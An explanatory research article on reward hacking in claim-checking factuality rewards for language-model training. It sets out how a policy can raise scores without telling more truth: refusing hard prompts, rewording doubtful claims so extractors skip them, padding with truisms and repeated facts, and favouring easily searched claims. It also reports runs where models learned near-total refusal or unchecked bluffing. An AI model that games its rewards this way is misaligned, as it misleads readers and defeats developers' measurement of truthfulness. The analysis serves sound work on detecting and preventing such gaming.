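# Gaming the Checking Pipeline in Factuality Rewards: Excluded Claims, Padding, Repetition and Verifier Errors

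## How a claim-checking reward scores an answer

A factuality reward is a score that developers use to train a language model to make fewer false statements. Language models write fluent text that often mixes correct information with invented details, a fault known as hallucination. One way to reduce it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

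A program can grade the answer to a mathematics problem by comparing the final result with a known solution. A biography or an account of a historical event has no such answer key and may contain dozens of separate claims. To compute a factuality reward, a program therefore splits the answer into short statements, looks for evidence on each one, and combines the results into a score. This score measures how well the answer agrees with the documents the program found, which is a proxy for truthfulness. A policy can raise the score in ways that leave the reader no better informed. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the reward rises without a matching rise in the quality its designers wanted to measure.

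### From an answer to a list of verdicts

The method began as a way to evaluate finished models. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) prompted several models to write short biographies and measured the percentage of facts in them that Wikipedia supported. Most later metrics share this general scheme, which *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls "Decompose-Then-Verify". In practice it has five steps: decomposition, selection, retrieval, verdict and aggregation.

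Decomposition splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A language model usually does the splitting. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit. Min and colleagues counted about 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score also depends on how finely the answer is split. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim with three parts, which counts as supported only if every part is. If a model got only the year wrong, this sentence would score zero out of one, but splitting it into three claims would give two out of three.

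The splitter also has to make each claim understandable on its own. FActScore's extraction could leave claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. VeriScore's extractor avoids this by reading up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after it, and replacing pronouns with names.

The metric then selects which claims to check. An answer may contain advice, opinions or figures of speech, and metrics differ in what they drop. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor to VeriScore, keeps statements that describe a single event or state and that a reliable outside source could confirm. Anything removed at this step does not affect the final score.

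Retrieval then gathers documents from the evidence source, the body of text that the checker may consult. FActScore uses Wikipedia. VeriScore sends the claim to Google Search as the query and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet. VeriScore's checker therefore reads short extracts, not full pages.

The verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with the evidence. VeriScore defines three labels. A claim is supported if the evidence backs all its parts and contradicts none, contradicted if the evidence contradicts at least one part, and inconclusive if the evidence is conflicting or leaves a part unsettled. In a study by Song and colleagues, people labeled 320 claims and marked 176 as supported, 9 as contradicted and 135 as inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the published metric combines "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one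 label, "unsupported".

That merger matters for training because the evidence contradicted only one in sixteen of the sample's 144 unsupported claims. The rest were unverifiable, meaning the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim for which the search finds no support gets the same label as a false one. FActScore has worked this way from the start, since it measures whether a chosen source supports a fact, regardless of whether the fact is true.

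Checking every claim in an answer is slow. SAFE, a 2024 metric by Jerry Wei and colleagues, performs five operations per claim, according to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025): it rewrites the claim to stand alone, checks its relevance, composes a query, runs the search and reaches a verdict. That delay is acceptable in evaluation, but a training run needs scores for thousands of new answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt VeriScore so that extraction, search and verification each run in parallel, which cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds. Small models trained only to check claims can also make such scoring practical as a reward, according to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026).

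### From verdicts to one number

Write T for the number of claims counted and S for the number marked supported. The simplest aggregate is factual precision:

P = S/T

Every claim has equal weight, so a subject's nationality counts for as much as the discovery that made the subject famous. Min and colleagues state equal weighting as an assumption of their metric.

For training, Chen and colleagues add one to the denominator:

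smoothed precision = S/(T + 1)

The stated purpose of adding 1 to the denominator is to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims; such an answer now scores 0. Amatya and colleagues rewrite the reward as PT/(T + 1), where P is precision and T is the number of claims. This form shows a side effect: at a fixed precision, the reward still grows with the number of claims. The effect is small. At a precision of 0.60, an answer with ten claims scores 0.545, one with twenty scores 0.571 and one with fifty scores 0.588, and the score stays below 0.60 however many claims are added.

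Precision on its own ignores how much an answer tells the reader. One correct sentence has a precision of 1, and so has a full page without an error. Researchers therefore track S itself under the name detail level. (The complete reward in Chen and colleagues' main formula has further terms for detail and relevance.) SAFE and VeriScore instead fold quantity into the score by means of a recall term:

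R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

An answer earns full recall once S, its number of supported claims, reaches K. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall, and is set to 0 when S is 0. True recall would require a list of every relevant fact, which nobody has. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being compared, so K depends on which models are included. Chen and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report S directly.

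If an answer has ten claims and the verifier marks six as supported, its precision is 0.60 and its smoothed precision is 6/11, or 0.545. With K set to 20, its recall is 0.30 and its F1@20 is 0.40. The table shows how each score changes when the answer gains or loses one claim.

| Version of the answer | S | T | Precision | Smoothed precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 0.600 | 0.545 | 0.400 |
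| One supported claim added | 7 | 11 | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.452 |
| One unsupported claim added | 6 | 11 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.387 |
| One unsupported claim removed | 6 | 9 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.414 |

### How training uses the number

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and the reward program scores them all. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Chen and colleagues sample four answers per prompt. Suppose the ten-claim answer scores 0.545 and the other three score 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The average is 0.436, so the ten-claim answer has an advantage of +0.109 and the weakest answer has one of −0.136.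 Over thousands of prompts, the policy shifts toward the features that distinguish higher-scoring answers from others in their group. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) treats the combination of a VeriScore reward and GRPO as a representative baseline.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group and averages the update over the length of each answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) shows that this averaging weakens the penalty on each word of a long, bad answer, so bad answers tend to get longer regardless of what the reward measures. The paper's corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops both steps. Chen and colleagues follow that version, which makes it easier to attribute changes in answer length to the reward.

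All the words in an answer share one advantage. When the ten-claim answer outscores its group, the update reinforces its four unsupported claims along with the six supported ones. A weak claim can therefore persist through much of training if it keeps appearing alongside well-supported ones. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning a model wrote for 100 questions and found that a substantial portion of the individual facts received credit of the wrong sign. Its remedy traces each claim back to the words that expressed it and adjusts the advantage for those words.

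### When one more claim pays

The arithmetic of smoothed precision gives an exact condition for when a longer answer earns more. Suppose the policy adds one claim, and let q be the probability that the verifier marks it supported. The total rises from T to T + 1, and the expected number of supported claims rises from S to S + q. The expected reward therefore goes up when

(S + q)/(T + 2) > S/(T + 1)

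Multiplying out gives (S + q)(T + 1) > S(T + 2), which reduces to q(T + 1) > S, or

q > S/(T + 1)

The right-hand side is the answer's current reward, so adding a claim raises the expected reward exactly when the claim's chance of a favourable verdict exceeds the current reward. The same threshold applies to adding several claims together if each has the same chance q. For the ten-claim answer, the threshold is 6/11 (about 55%), so adding a claim with a 60% chance of support raises the expected reward, while adding one with a 50% chance lowers it.

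The effect of an extra claim on the reward shows up through sampling, without the policy working it out beforehand, because some answers in a group will include the claim and others will not. In a group of four, a claim that raises one answer's reward raises the group's average by only a quarter as much, so that answer's advantage also rises.

The threshold rises with the quality of the answer. An answer with two supported claims out of ten has a reward of 0.18, so adding a claim with a 25% chance of being supported would raise the expected reward. An answer with nine out of ten has a reward of 0.82, so adding a claim with a 75% chance would lower it. Smoothed precision thus encourages guessing on subjects where the policy is usually inaccurate and discourages probable statements where it is usually accurate. Answers with low precision are common enough. In Min and colleagues' biographies,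 ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known subjects to 16% for the most obscure.

The threshold for adding a claim is lower under F1@K. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and the same derivation shows that an extra claim raises the expected score when q exceeds S/(T + K), which is half the current score. The ten-claim answer has an F1@20 of 0.40, so any added claim with more than a 20% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proved a similar result, that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximises its F1 score by accepting every item whose probability exceeds half the best achievable F1. Once S reaches K, recall cannot rise further, and the threshold jumps to slightly above the answer's precision.

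In all these formulas q is the chance of a favourable verdict, which is a different thing from the chance that the claim is true. The two come apart whenever the verifier errs. Let t be the probability that the claim is true, a the probability that the verifier marks a true claim supported, and b the probability that it marks a false claim supported. Then

q = ta + (1 − t)b

A verifier makes a false reject when it marks a true claim unsupported, and a false accept when it marks a false claim supported. Adding a true claim about an obscure town, for which the search finds evidence only 40% of the time, lowers the ten-claim answer's expected reward from 0.545 to 0.533. Adding instead a false claim that the verifier accepts 60% of the time raises the expected reward to 0.550, so training on this reward would favour the false claim.

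The one careful audit of VeriScore found that its mistakes were mostly rejections of claims it should have accepted. Amatya and colleagues had two of their team label 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. Among the claims on which the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. For a policy, then, many true statements have a q well below 1, and the safest claims to add are those whose evidence is easy to find.

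A policy can therefore gain in four ways without telling more truth. It can keep doubtful statements out of T, so that they do not lower the score. It can reword a supported claim, which adds one to both S and T each time. It can choose claims that nobody would dispute, which have a q close to 1 in almost any answer. It can also influence how the verifier reaches its verdict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) observes that, outside mathematics and code, the verifier is only a proxy for what its designers want.

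## 2023–2024: scoring rules that leave some claims out

The simplest way to raise factual precision is to keep doubtful statements out of T, the number of claims counted. The metrics FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, which later training methods reused as rewards, each exclude different text from the score. These exclusions determine which text the score describes in an evaluation and, in training, also which text the policy can produce without penalty.

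### What each metric counts

FActScore breaks every sentence of a biography into atomic facts, but it averages scores over only the prompts that the model answers. Min and colleagues wrote rules to detect refusals and excluded those responses. ChatGPT refused 14.2% of the prompts, so its published score of 58.3% covers only the other 85.8%. Counting each refusal as zero would lower the score to 50.0%.

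A model can therefore raise its FActScore by refusing prompts about the subjects it knows least. If its precision would be 0.80 on one prompt and 0.16 on another, it averages 0.48 if it answers both and scores 0.80 if it refuses the second. Min and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per answer alongside the score. The effect does occur in trained models. Amatya and colleagues retested one whose accuracy on attempted questions rose while its number of correct answers fell.

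Off-topic facts, by contrast, count against the model. The human annotators labeled them "Irrelevant" without checking them, but the facts stay in the denominator. ChatGPT's labels were 50.0% supported, 27.5% not supported and 8.3% irrelevant, and only dividing 50.0 by the sum of all three gives its published score of 58.3%. The rule lowered PerplexityAI's score the most, from 85.4% to 71.5%, because this search-based system often copied unrelated search results into its biographies. The automatic version of FActScore has no label for irrelevance, because it uses a language model to judge only whether each fact is true or false.

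A fact that Wikipedia does not mention counts as unsupported. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. They classed seven as errors that can be found only by reading the whole page, often because the page omits something it should have mentioned if true. One example was a statement that Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. Another five were subjective statements, some of which PerplexityAI had copied from Wikipedia.

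SAFE starts from FActScore's extraction prompt and adds a relevance check. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of AI-assisted oversight that used the metric, lists three possible outcomes for each claim: supported, irrelevant or unsupported. SAFE leaves irrelevant claims out of the count and treats claims without supporting search results as unsupported. A refusal contains no supported claims, so its F1@K is zero.

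VeriScore excludes some content at the first step, where its extractor skips advice, fiction and subjective opinion. When Song and colleagues ran the extractor on GPT-4's answers, it extracted 2.08 claims per sentence from biographies, 0.92 from everyday chatbot conversations and 0.03 from short stories. VeriScore doesn't check relevance, so an off-topic claim raises the score if search results support it.

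| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that yields no claim | None, apart from refusals | None at extraction | Advice, opinion, fiction |
| Refusal | Left out of the average | Scores 0 | Scores 0 |
| Off-topic claim | Human version: counts against the answer | Dropped | Counted like any other |
| Claim that the evidence does not settle | Not supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

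### The case for checking only some statements

Song and colleagues designed VeriScore because they objected that FActScore and SAFE treat all text as if it could be split into short statements and checked. Explanatory prose, for example, mixes facts with other material. A passage on plant pigments may compare betacyanin to a superhero's cape, and an extractor that takes everything will send the comparison to a search engine. SAFE's extractor produced "My grandpa assembled a TV", which no search could settle, and "3.2 is a number", which nobody needs to check.

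The other obstacle is that some factual claims lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing whether one solidified the other. Keeping the sentence whole avoids this error but makes support harder to find, because a search result must then connect the parts.

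To test VeriScore's extractor, Song and colleagues showed three people pairs of claim lists from 120 texts and asked which list had the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. This margin overstates the difference between the full pipelines, because the comparison left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check removes some of the non-claims the raters objected to. The raters also judged the lists on the property VeriScore's extractor was designed for. Still, *Confirmation bias* also suggests that SAFE doesn't exclude enough unverifiable content, since it added a filter before SAFE that kept only statements a Google search could verify.

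Song and colleagues also argue that the relevance check does harm. They ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the check removed 11% of 211 claims. Of the removed claims, 58% were relevant and should have stayed, while the rest were tautologies or not claims. In an answer to a request for especially beautiful castles, the check discarded the construction dates of a castle that the answer had named. The error rate is uncertain because only about 23 claims were removed, but the castle example shows how a policy could benefit from a mistaken exclusion, since a false date that the check discards would not lower its score.

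SAFE's designers had justified the check with a made-up example in which a model asked about the Eiffel Tower adds that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues replied that they never saw this happen in their experiments. Their reply is reasonable for evaluation, but it is weak evidence about training, where a reward for supported claims encourages a policy to add such sentences.

### Why an uncounted claim can be worth more than a counted one

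A sentence that the extractor skips leaves precision at S/T. A counted claim with a chance q of being marked supported changes it to (S + q)/(T + 1) on average, which is lower whenever

q < S/T

If a claim's chance of being found supported is lower than the answer's current precision, the policy's expected reward is higher when the claim is left out of the count.

Suppose the ten-claim answer with six supported claims rewords its other four so that the extractor skips them. "The mayor resigned over the scandal in 1962" might become "It is tempting to picture the mayor leaving in disgrace". A reader would come away believing much the same thing, but T falls from 10 to 6, which raises precision from 0.60 to 1.00 and smoothed precision from 0.545 to 0.857. F1@20 rises only from 0.400 to 0.462, because the number of supported claims, and therefore recall, stays the same. If the other three answers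 in the training group score 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 on smoothed precision, the rewording more than triples this answer's advantage, from 0.109 to 0.343.

Deleting the four claims would have the same effect on these scores. A precision reward therefore gives the same score to a model that omits what it does not know and a model that states it in a form the extractor ignores. Adding a separate judge of overall quality could make this problem worse, because the judge evaluates the whole answer and may score the fuller text higher.

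Ambiguity can also keep claims from being scored. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) introduces Claimify, an extractor that identifies text with several plausible readings that the context does not resolve. Fact-checkers have good reason to set such sentences aside, but a reward that did the same would encourage vague writing.

### Three treatments of a claim that the evidence cannot settle

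For some extracted claims, the evidence offers neither support nor contradiction. A scoring rule can count such a claim as unsupported, exclude it from the score, or accept it because nothing contradicts it. All three metrics use the first, strict rule. In late 2025, developers began training on rewards that use the third, lenient rule.

Let s be the probability that the evidence supports an added claim and c the probability that it contradicts the claim. With the remaining probability, 1 − s − c, the evidence settles nothing. If P is the answer's current precision, adding the claim raises expected precision under these conditions:

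- Count it as unsupported: s > P
- Leave it out: s/(s + c) > P
- Let it pass unless contradicted: 1 − c > P

The second condition holds because an unsettled claim changes neither S nor T, so only the balance between support and contradiction matters.

The table applies the three rules to the ten-claim answer, whose precision is 0.600 before the addition. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

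| Added claim | s | c | Counted as unsupported | Left out | Passes unless contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, well documented | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.635 |
| True, obscure | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.635 |
| Invented detail, obscure subject | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.547 | 0.599 | 0.634 |
| False, well-documented subject | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.550 | 0.569 | 0.582 |

The strict rule discourages both the invented detail and the obscure true claim. The lenient rule rewards both almost equally, so a policy can gain reward by inventing details that nobody has written about. Leaving unsettled claims out moves the reward in the right direction in all four rows, but the penalty for the invented detail is only 0.001, so even a small additional benefit from a fuller answer would outweigh it.

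The scoring rule also changes how accurate a model appears. In Song and colleagues' sample of 320 hand-labeled claims, precision is 55% under the strict rule, 95% if unsettled claims are excluded and 97% if they count as correct.

The two softer rules are also harder to implement because they require a verifier that can distinguish contradiction from missing evidence. Song and colleagues found that language models performed worse when choosing among three labels instead of two.

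### What the strict rule does to obscure truths

A true claim can fail the check because the search returned the wrong text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* gives the example of a statement that the actor Antonio Gasalla appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it, but SAFE marked it unsupported because the Google snippets did not say so explicitly.

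Song and colleagues looked for a pattern in 80 claims that GPT-4o had made, half of them marked supported and half unsupported. The supported claims resembled encyclopedia entries and matched the wording or meaning of a search result. No evidence directly contradicted any of the unsupported ones. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The researchers searched extensively and found nothing for or against it. They concluded that the system often cannot show whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

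The choice of source also affects precision. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, biography precision fell by about twenty points.

Used as a training signal, this scoring favors claims that many web pages already make. A policy asked about a minor composer gets a higher reward for stating the composer's nationality and profession than for describing an early work that only a local archive records. Short, encyclopedic statements also score better than explanations of cause and effect, because a snippet rarely connects the cause to the effect. The policy would learn to leave out some correct and useful information because the evidence source does not cover it.

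The strict rule removes the reward for inventing claims without requiring proof that they are false, and such proof seldom exists for obscure subjects. A wider evidence source would reduce the harm to true claims while keeping this advantage.

### Evidence from training runs

The incentive to hide claims from an extractor follows from the scoring formula. The FActScore and VeriScore evaluations tested models not trained against those metrics, so they cannot show whether a policy would learn to hide claims.

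The closest training evidence comes from simpler tasks. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) gave models a choice between an answer that earned a fixed reward without a check and an answer that a program could test. In the coding task, for example, the model saw a Python function and could call it correct, which always earned b. It could instead call the function buggy and supply an input meant to make it fail, which earned r if the function did fail. When the function is buggy and a fraction p of these attempts succeeds, an attempt earns pr on average, while calling the function correct is a bluff that earns b.

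Bottman and Oblomkov trained models in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics with an "I don't know" option. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model giving the unchecked answer almost every time. In six conditions, they found a ratio low enough that every run with a working checker ended that way. Just below 1, only some runs did, because training sometimes improved the attempts fast enough to make them worthwhile.

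The condition for hiding a claim has the same form. A skipped sentence leaves precision unchanged, so it is worth as much as a claim whose chance of support, q, equals the current precision, P. Replacing b with P, p with q and r with 1 turns pr/b < 1 into q < P. However, each answer in those experiments contained one decision and received its own reward, while dozens of claims in a biography share one reward, so the signal to hide any particular claim is much weaker.

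Models can learn to refuse whole questions when refusing earns more reward. Amatya and colleagues trained models with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal, so refusing has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below two thirds. Four of their runs ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%. A fifth, with extra preparatory training and a lower learning rate, stayed near 0.2%, so the reward alone did not determine the result.

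### Rewarding the share of claims that can be checked

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, address the problem by rewarding the policy for writing checkable claims. Their system, CURE, makes the policy reason first and then list numbered claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A separate prompt turns the list into the final answer and forbids adding facts. A claim left off the list should therefore also be missing from the answer, which removes the main benefit of hiding it.

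The verifiability reward is

r_ver = claims judged verifiable / all claims listed

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judges each claim from its wording alone, without evidence. A claim passes if it is specific, objective and factual. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, Liu and Wang add r_ver to a relevance score and a faithfulness score, which is the share of listed claims that accurately restate the reasoning. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

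In the last stage, verifiability becomes a condition, and an answer gets −1 unless its verifiability, relevance and faithfulness each exceed 0.7. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of (z − 0.6) over all claims, where z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for any other. A correct claim thus adds 0.4 and an incorrect one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward when it has more than a 60% chance of being judged correct, regardless of how good the rest of the answer is. Smoothed precision has no such fixed threshold. Liu and Wang tried deducting between 0 and 1 per claim and found that 0.6 best balanced accuracy and recall. At 1, even a correct claim adds nothing, and the model became too cautious.

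All three scores rose after the first stage, relevance most of all. The same Llama model both supplied the rewards and measured the improvement, however, so the result cannot rule out that the policy had learned to satisfy that particular judge. Factual accuracy dipped slightly at this stage and rose only afterward:

| Training completed | LongFact accuracy (%) | Biography accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
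| None (base model) | 74.5 | 45.7 |
| Supervised training on the format | 85.1 | 51.5 |
| Reward for verifiability, relevance and faithfulness | 83.7 | 49.2 |
| Training to match confidence to correctness | 89.8 | 64.7 |
| Reward for correct claims | 90.2 | 65.9 |

Liu and Wang defend the early stage as preparation for the later ones, arguing that vague claims would add noise to the factuality reward. That is plausible, but they did not train a version without the verifiability term, so its separate effect is unknown.

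The final accuracies also depend on exclusions. CURE drops claims whose stated confidence is below 0.8 before it writes the answer. Liu and Wang retried badly formatted outputs up to three times and discarded prompts that still failed. They also scored CURE on its own list of claims, but used VeriScore to extract the claims for the competing methods. They measured recall separately, against reference lists of facts, and report that it stayed competitive with the base model's, which suggests that CURE did not become accurate merely by saying very little.

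Under this formula, an answer with ten acceptable claims, three of them correct, earns 3 − 6 = −3, which is less than the −1 for an answer that breaks the format. On a difficult subject, a malformed answer can therefore score higher than an honest attempt, although a short answer would score higher than either.

An obscure true claim can also be penalized even when its wording is verifiable. "The mill closed in March 1911" is specific and objective, so the judge should pass it, but if no search result mentions the mill, the claim still lowers the score by 0.6. The policy can also raise the share of verifiable claims without fixing the vague ones, and only the relevance judge guards against this. An answer with six verifiable claims out of ten fails the 0.7 threshold. Adding four obviously true statements raises the share to 10 out of 14, or 0.71, which passes, and each of the four adds another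 0.4 in the final stage.

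## 2024: raising the score by repeating claims and stating the obvious

Repeating a supported claim in different words and stating the obvious can both raise factual precision. Jiang and colleagues measured how much these two tricks can raise the score, at a time when developers had begun tuning models to get higher FActScores. They also built Core, a filter that removes repeated and obvious claims before the verifier checks the rest.

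### What repetition and truisms can earn

If the ten-claim answer restates one of its six supported claims ten more times in different words, S rises from 6 to 16 and T from 10 to 20. Precision rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and smoothed precision from 0.545 to 0.762, even though the four unsupported claims are still in the answer. F1@20 doubles from 0.40 to 0.80 because its recall term counts each copy as a new fact. Each copy adds (T − S)/(T(T + 1)) to precision, where S and T are the counts before that copy is added. The gain falls from 0.036 for the first copy to 0.011 for the tenth, and it takes thirty copies to reach a precision of 0.90.

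A language model will write repetitive, obvious claims on request. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami and paraphrase it several times. It wrote that Rami is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and is a player in a football league.

They then tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the older, weaker GPT-2 to write this way when given FActScore's ordinary request for a biography. To make the training texts, they wrote five examples by hand in each of two styles and used them to prompt Mistral for more texts about people from a set of 1,024. In one style, the text states truisms, such as that Song Kang has a name and won't live forever. In the other, it repeats one easy fact around twenty times, for example that Emmett Skilton hails from New Zealand, has roots in New Zealand and has New Zealand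 on his birth certificate.

Mistral's ordinary biographies had a FActScore of 54.0%. Truisms raised this to 83.0%, and repetition raised it to 78.0%. Under SAFE, both styles scored above 80%. GPT-2 reached 82.2% with truisms, so a model needs almost no knowledge of its subject to get a high score. Its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4%, probably because repetition helps only if the model knows at least one true fact to repeat.

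In another experiment, the researchers extracted the supported claims from biographies, used GPT-3.5 to falsify each claim with a probability of one half, and merged the results into fluent summaries. They then appended sentences from the tuned models. Fewer than ten added sentences could raise a damaged summary's score above that of the clean original. The clean originals may have scored low, since about half the claims in a damaged summary remain true. If five out of ten claims are true, adding one truism raises the score past 54%, but it would take sixteen to pass a clean text at 80%.

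These experiments show that the scores can be inflated, but the researchers taught the models both tricks by example and did not test whether a policy would discover them through reinforcement learning.

### How Core chooses the claims that count

Core takes claims from any existing decomposer. It compares every pair using an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another, and links two claims if either implies the other. "Rami is a professional footballer" implies "Rami plays football", so only one of them can count. Core also uses the classifier to compare each claim with its source sentence, to catch claims that the decomposer invented.

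Core next weights each claim by how surprising it is. This requires a list of "bleached claims", statements that hold for nearly any subject of the same kind. For biographies, Jiang and colleagues use nine, including "X is a person", "X breathes" and "somebody knows X". A second model estimates P(c | h), the probability that claim c is true given bleached claim h. The weight is

w(c) = min over h of [−log P(c | h)] − ε

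where ε is a small constant. If a bleached claim makes c almost certain, the logarithm is close to zero and subtracting ε makes the weight negative. As a safeguard, an ordinary entailment model also excludes any claim that a bleached claim implies.

The last step is an integer program, an optimization whose variables must be whole numbers. Let xᵢ be 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it. Core maximizes

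Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to three constraints:

- xᵢ is 0 or 1 for every claim
- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every linked pair
- Σ dᵢxᵢ ≤ 0

Here dᵢ is f − 1 if the source sentence implies claim i, and f if it does not. If Core keeps n claims, k of which are implied by their source sentences, the last sum equals nf − k. This is at most zero only when k/n is at least f, so the user can set f as the minimum share of faithful claims.

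As an example small enough to solve by hand, suppose an answer about the astronaut Michael Collins yields five claims, each faithful to the sentence it came from. The probabilities are invented, and ε is 0.05.

| Claim | P(c \| h) | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collins was Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 in 1969 | 0.001 | 6.86 | Supported |
| B. Collins was Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11 | 0.003 | 5.76 | Supported |
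| C. Collins was a pilot | 0.05 | 2.95 | Supported |
| D. Collins was born in Paris | 0.02 | 3.86 | Unsupported |
| E. Collins is a person | 0.99 | −0.04 | Supported |

A implies B and C, and B implies C, so Core can keep at most one of the three. All four other claims imply E, which also has a negative weight, so Core drops it. A with D has the highest total weight, 10.72, compared with 9.62 for B with D and 6.81 for C with D. Core sends A and D to the verifier, and precision falls from 4/5 to 1/2. If every claim had a weight of 1, these three pairs would tie, and the program might keep "Collins was a pilot" and discard the claim about the Apollo mission.

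The weights also determine whether Core keeps a compound claim or its parts. If one claim implies two narrower ones that do not imply each other, Core keeps the compound claim when its probability is lower than the product of theirs. This prevents a policy from raising its score by listing every alternative when it can't identify the correct one. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a coin that "lands head and tail". Counting only the two parts would give the sentence a score of 50%, but Core keeps the impossible compound claim and gives it zero.

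### Scores with and without Core

The table gives factual precision before and after adding Core, in percent.

| Domain and metric | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, truisms | Mistral, repetition | GPT-2, truisms | GPT-2, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.68 | 35.4 → 5.35 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.35 | 36.0 → 4.37 |
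| Culture, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.41 | 72.7 → 1.00 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.68 | 80.7 → 1.22 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.23 | 87.3 → 1.76 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.07 |

With Core, ordinary text scores highest in every row. The damaged biographies also stay below the clean ones, however many sentences the researchers add. Scores for ordinary biographies drop only a little, but those for ordinary medical answers drop twelve points, so the filter removes some supported claims from unpadded text.

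The test favored Core in one respect, because the truisms the models learned to write (a person exists, breathes, has certain abilities) closely resemble the bleached claims Core checks for. The study did not train any model against Core, so it doesn't show whether a policy can find truisms outside Core's list.

### How finely a decomposer splits the text

The number of claims extracted from a text depends on the decomposer, even without padding. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) ran several decomposers on the same 6,000 biographies, written by 12 language models. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average FActScore from 24.1% to 35.3%.

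The lowest score came from a method based on a grammatical parser. About 14% of its claims did not follow from the sentences they came from. For example, it extracted "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The other methods' scores ranged only from 33.0% to 35.3%, even though their claim counts still differed by a factor of two. The coarsest and finest decomposers both scored 33.0%.

A reward that includes level of detail is much more sensitive to the decomposer than one based on precision alone, because the number of supported claims varies far more. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 7 supported claims per biography with the coarsest decomposer and 14 with the finest. With K set to 20, the same text would have a recall of 0.33 or 0.72, depending on the decomposer.

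Decomposition errors can also lower the score of the model that wrote the text. When Wanner and colleagues dropped claims that were not supported by the sentence they came from, ChatGPT's score with FActScore's own decomposer rose from 52.2% to 59.9%. GPT-4 scored higher than ChatGPT with every decomposer except the parser, which reversed their order.

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how widely the number of extracted claims can vary between decomposers. A two-sentence passage says that the tennis player Gabriela Sabatini retired in 1996, took up fashion and fragrance design, and established a foundation that supports children's education and sports programs in Argentina. The table shows how many claims each decomposer extracted and what precision would be if the passage had a single error.

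| Decomposer | Claims | Only the year is wrong | Only the country is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| WiCE, a prompt from earlier work | 7 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| FActScore | 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wanner and colleagues | 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

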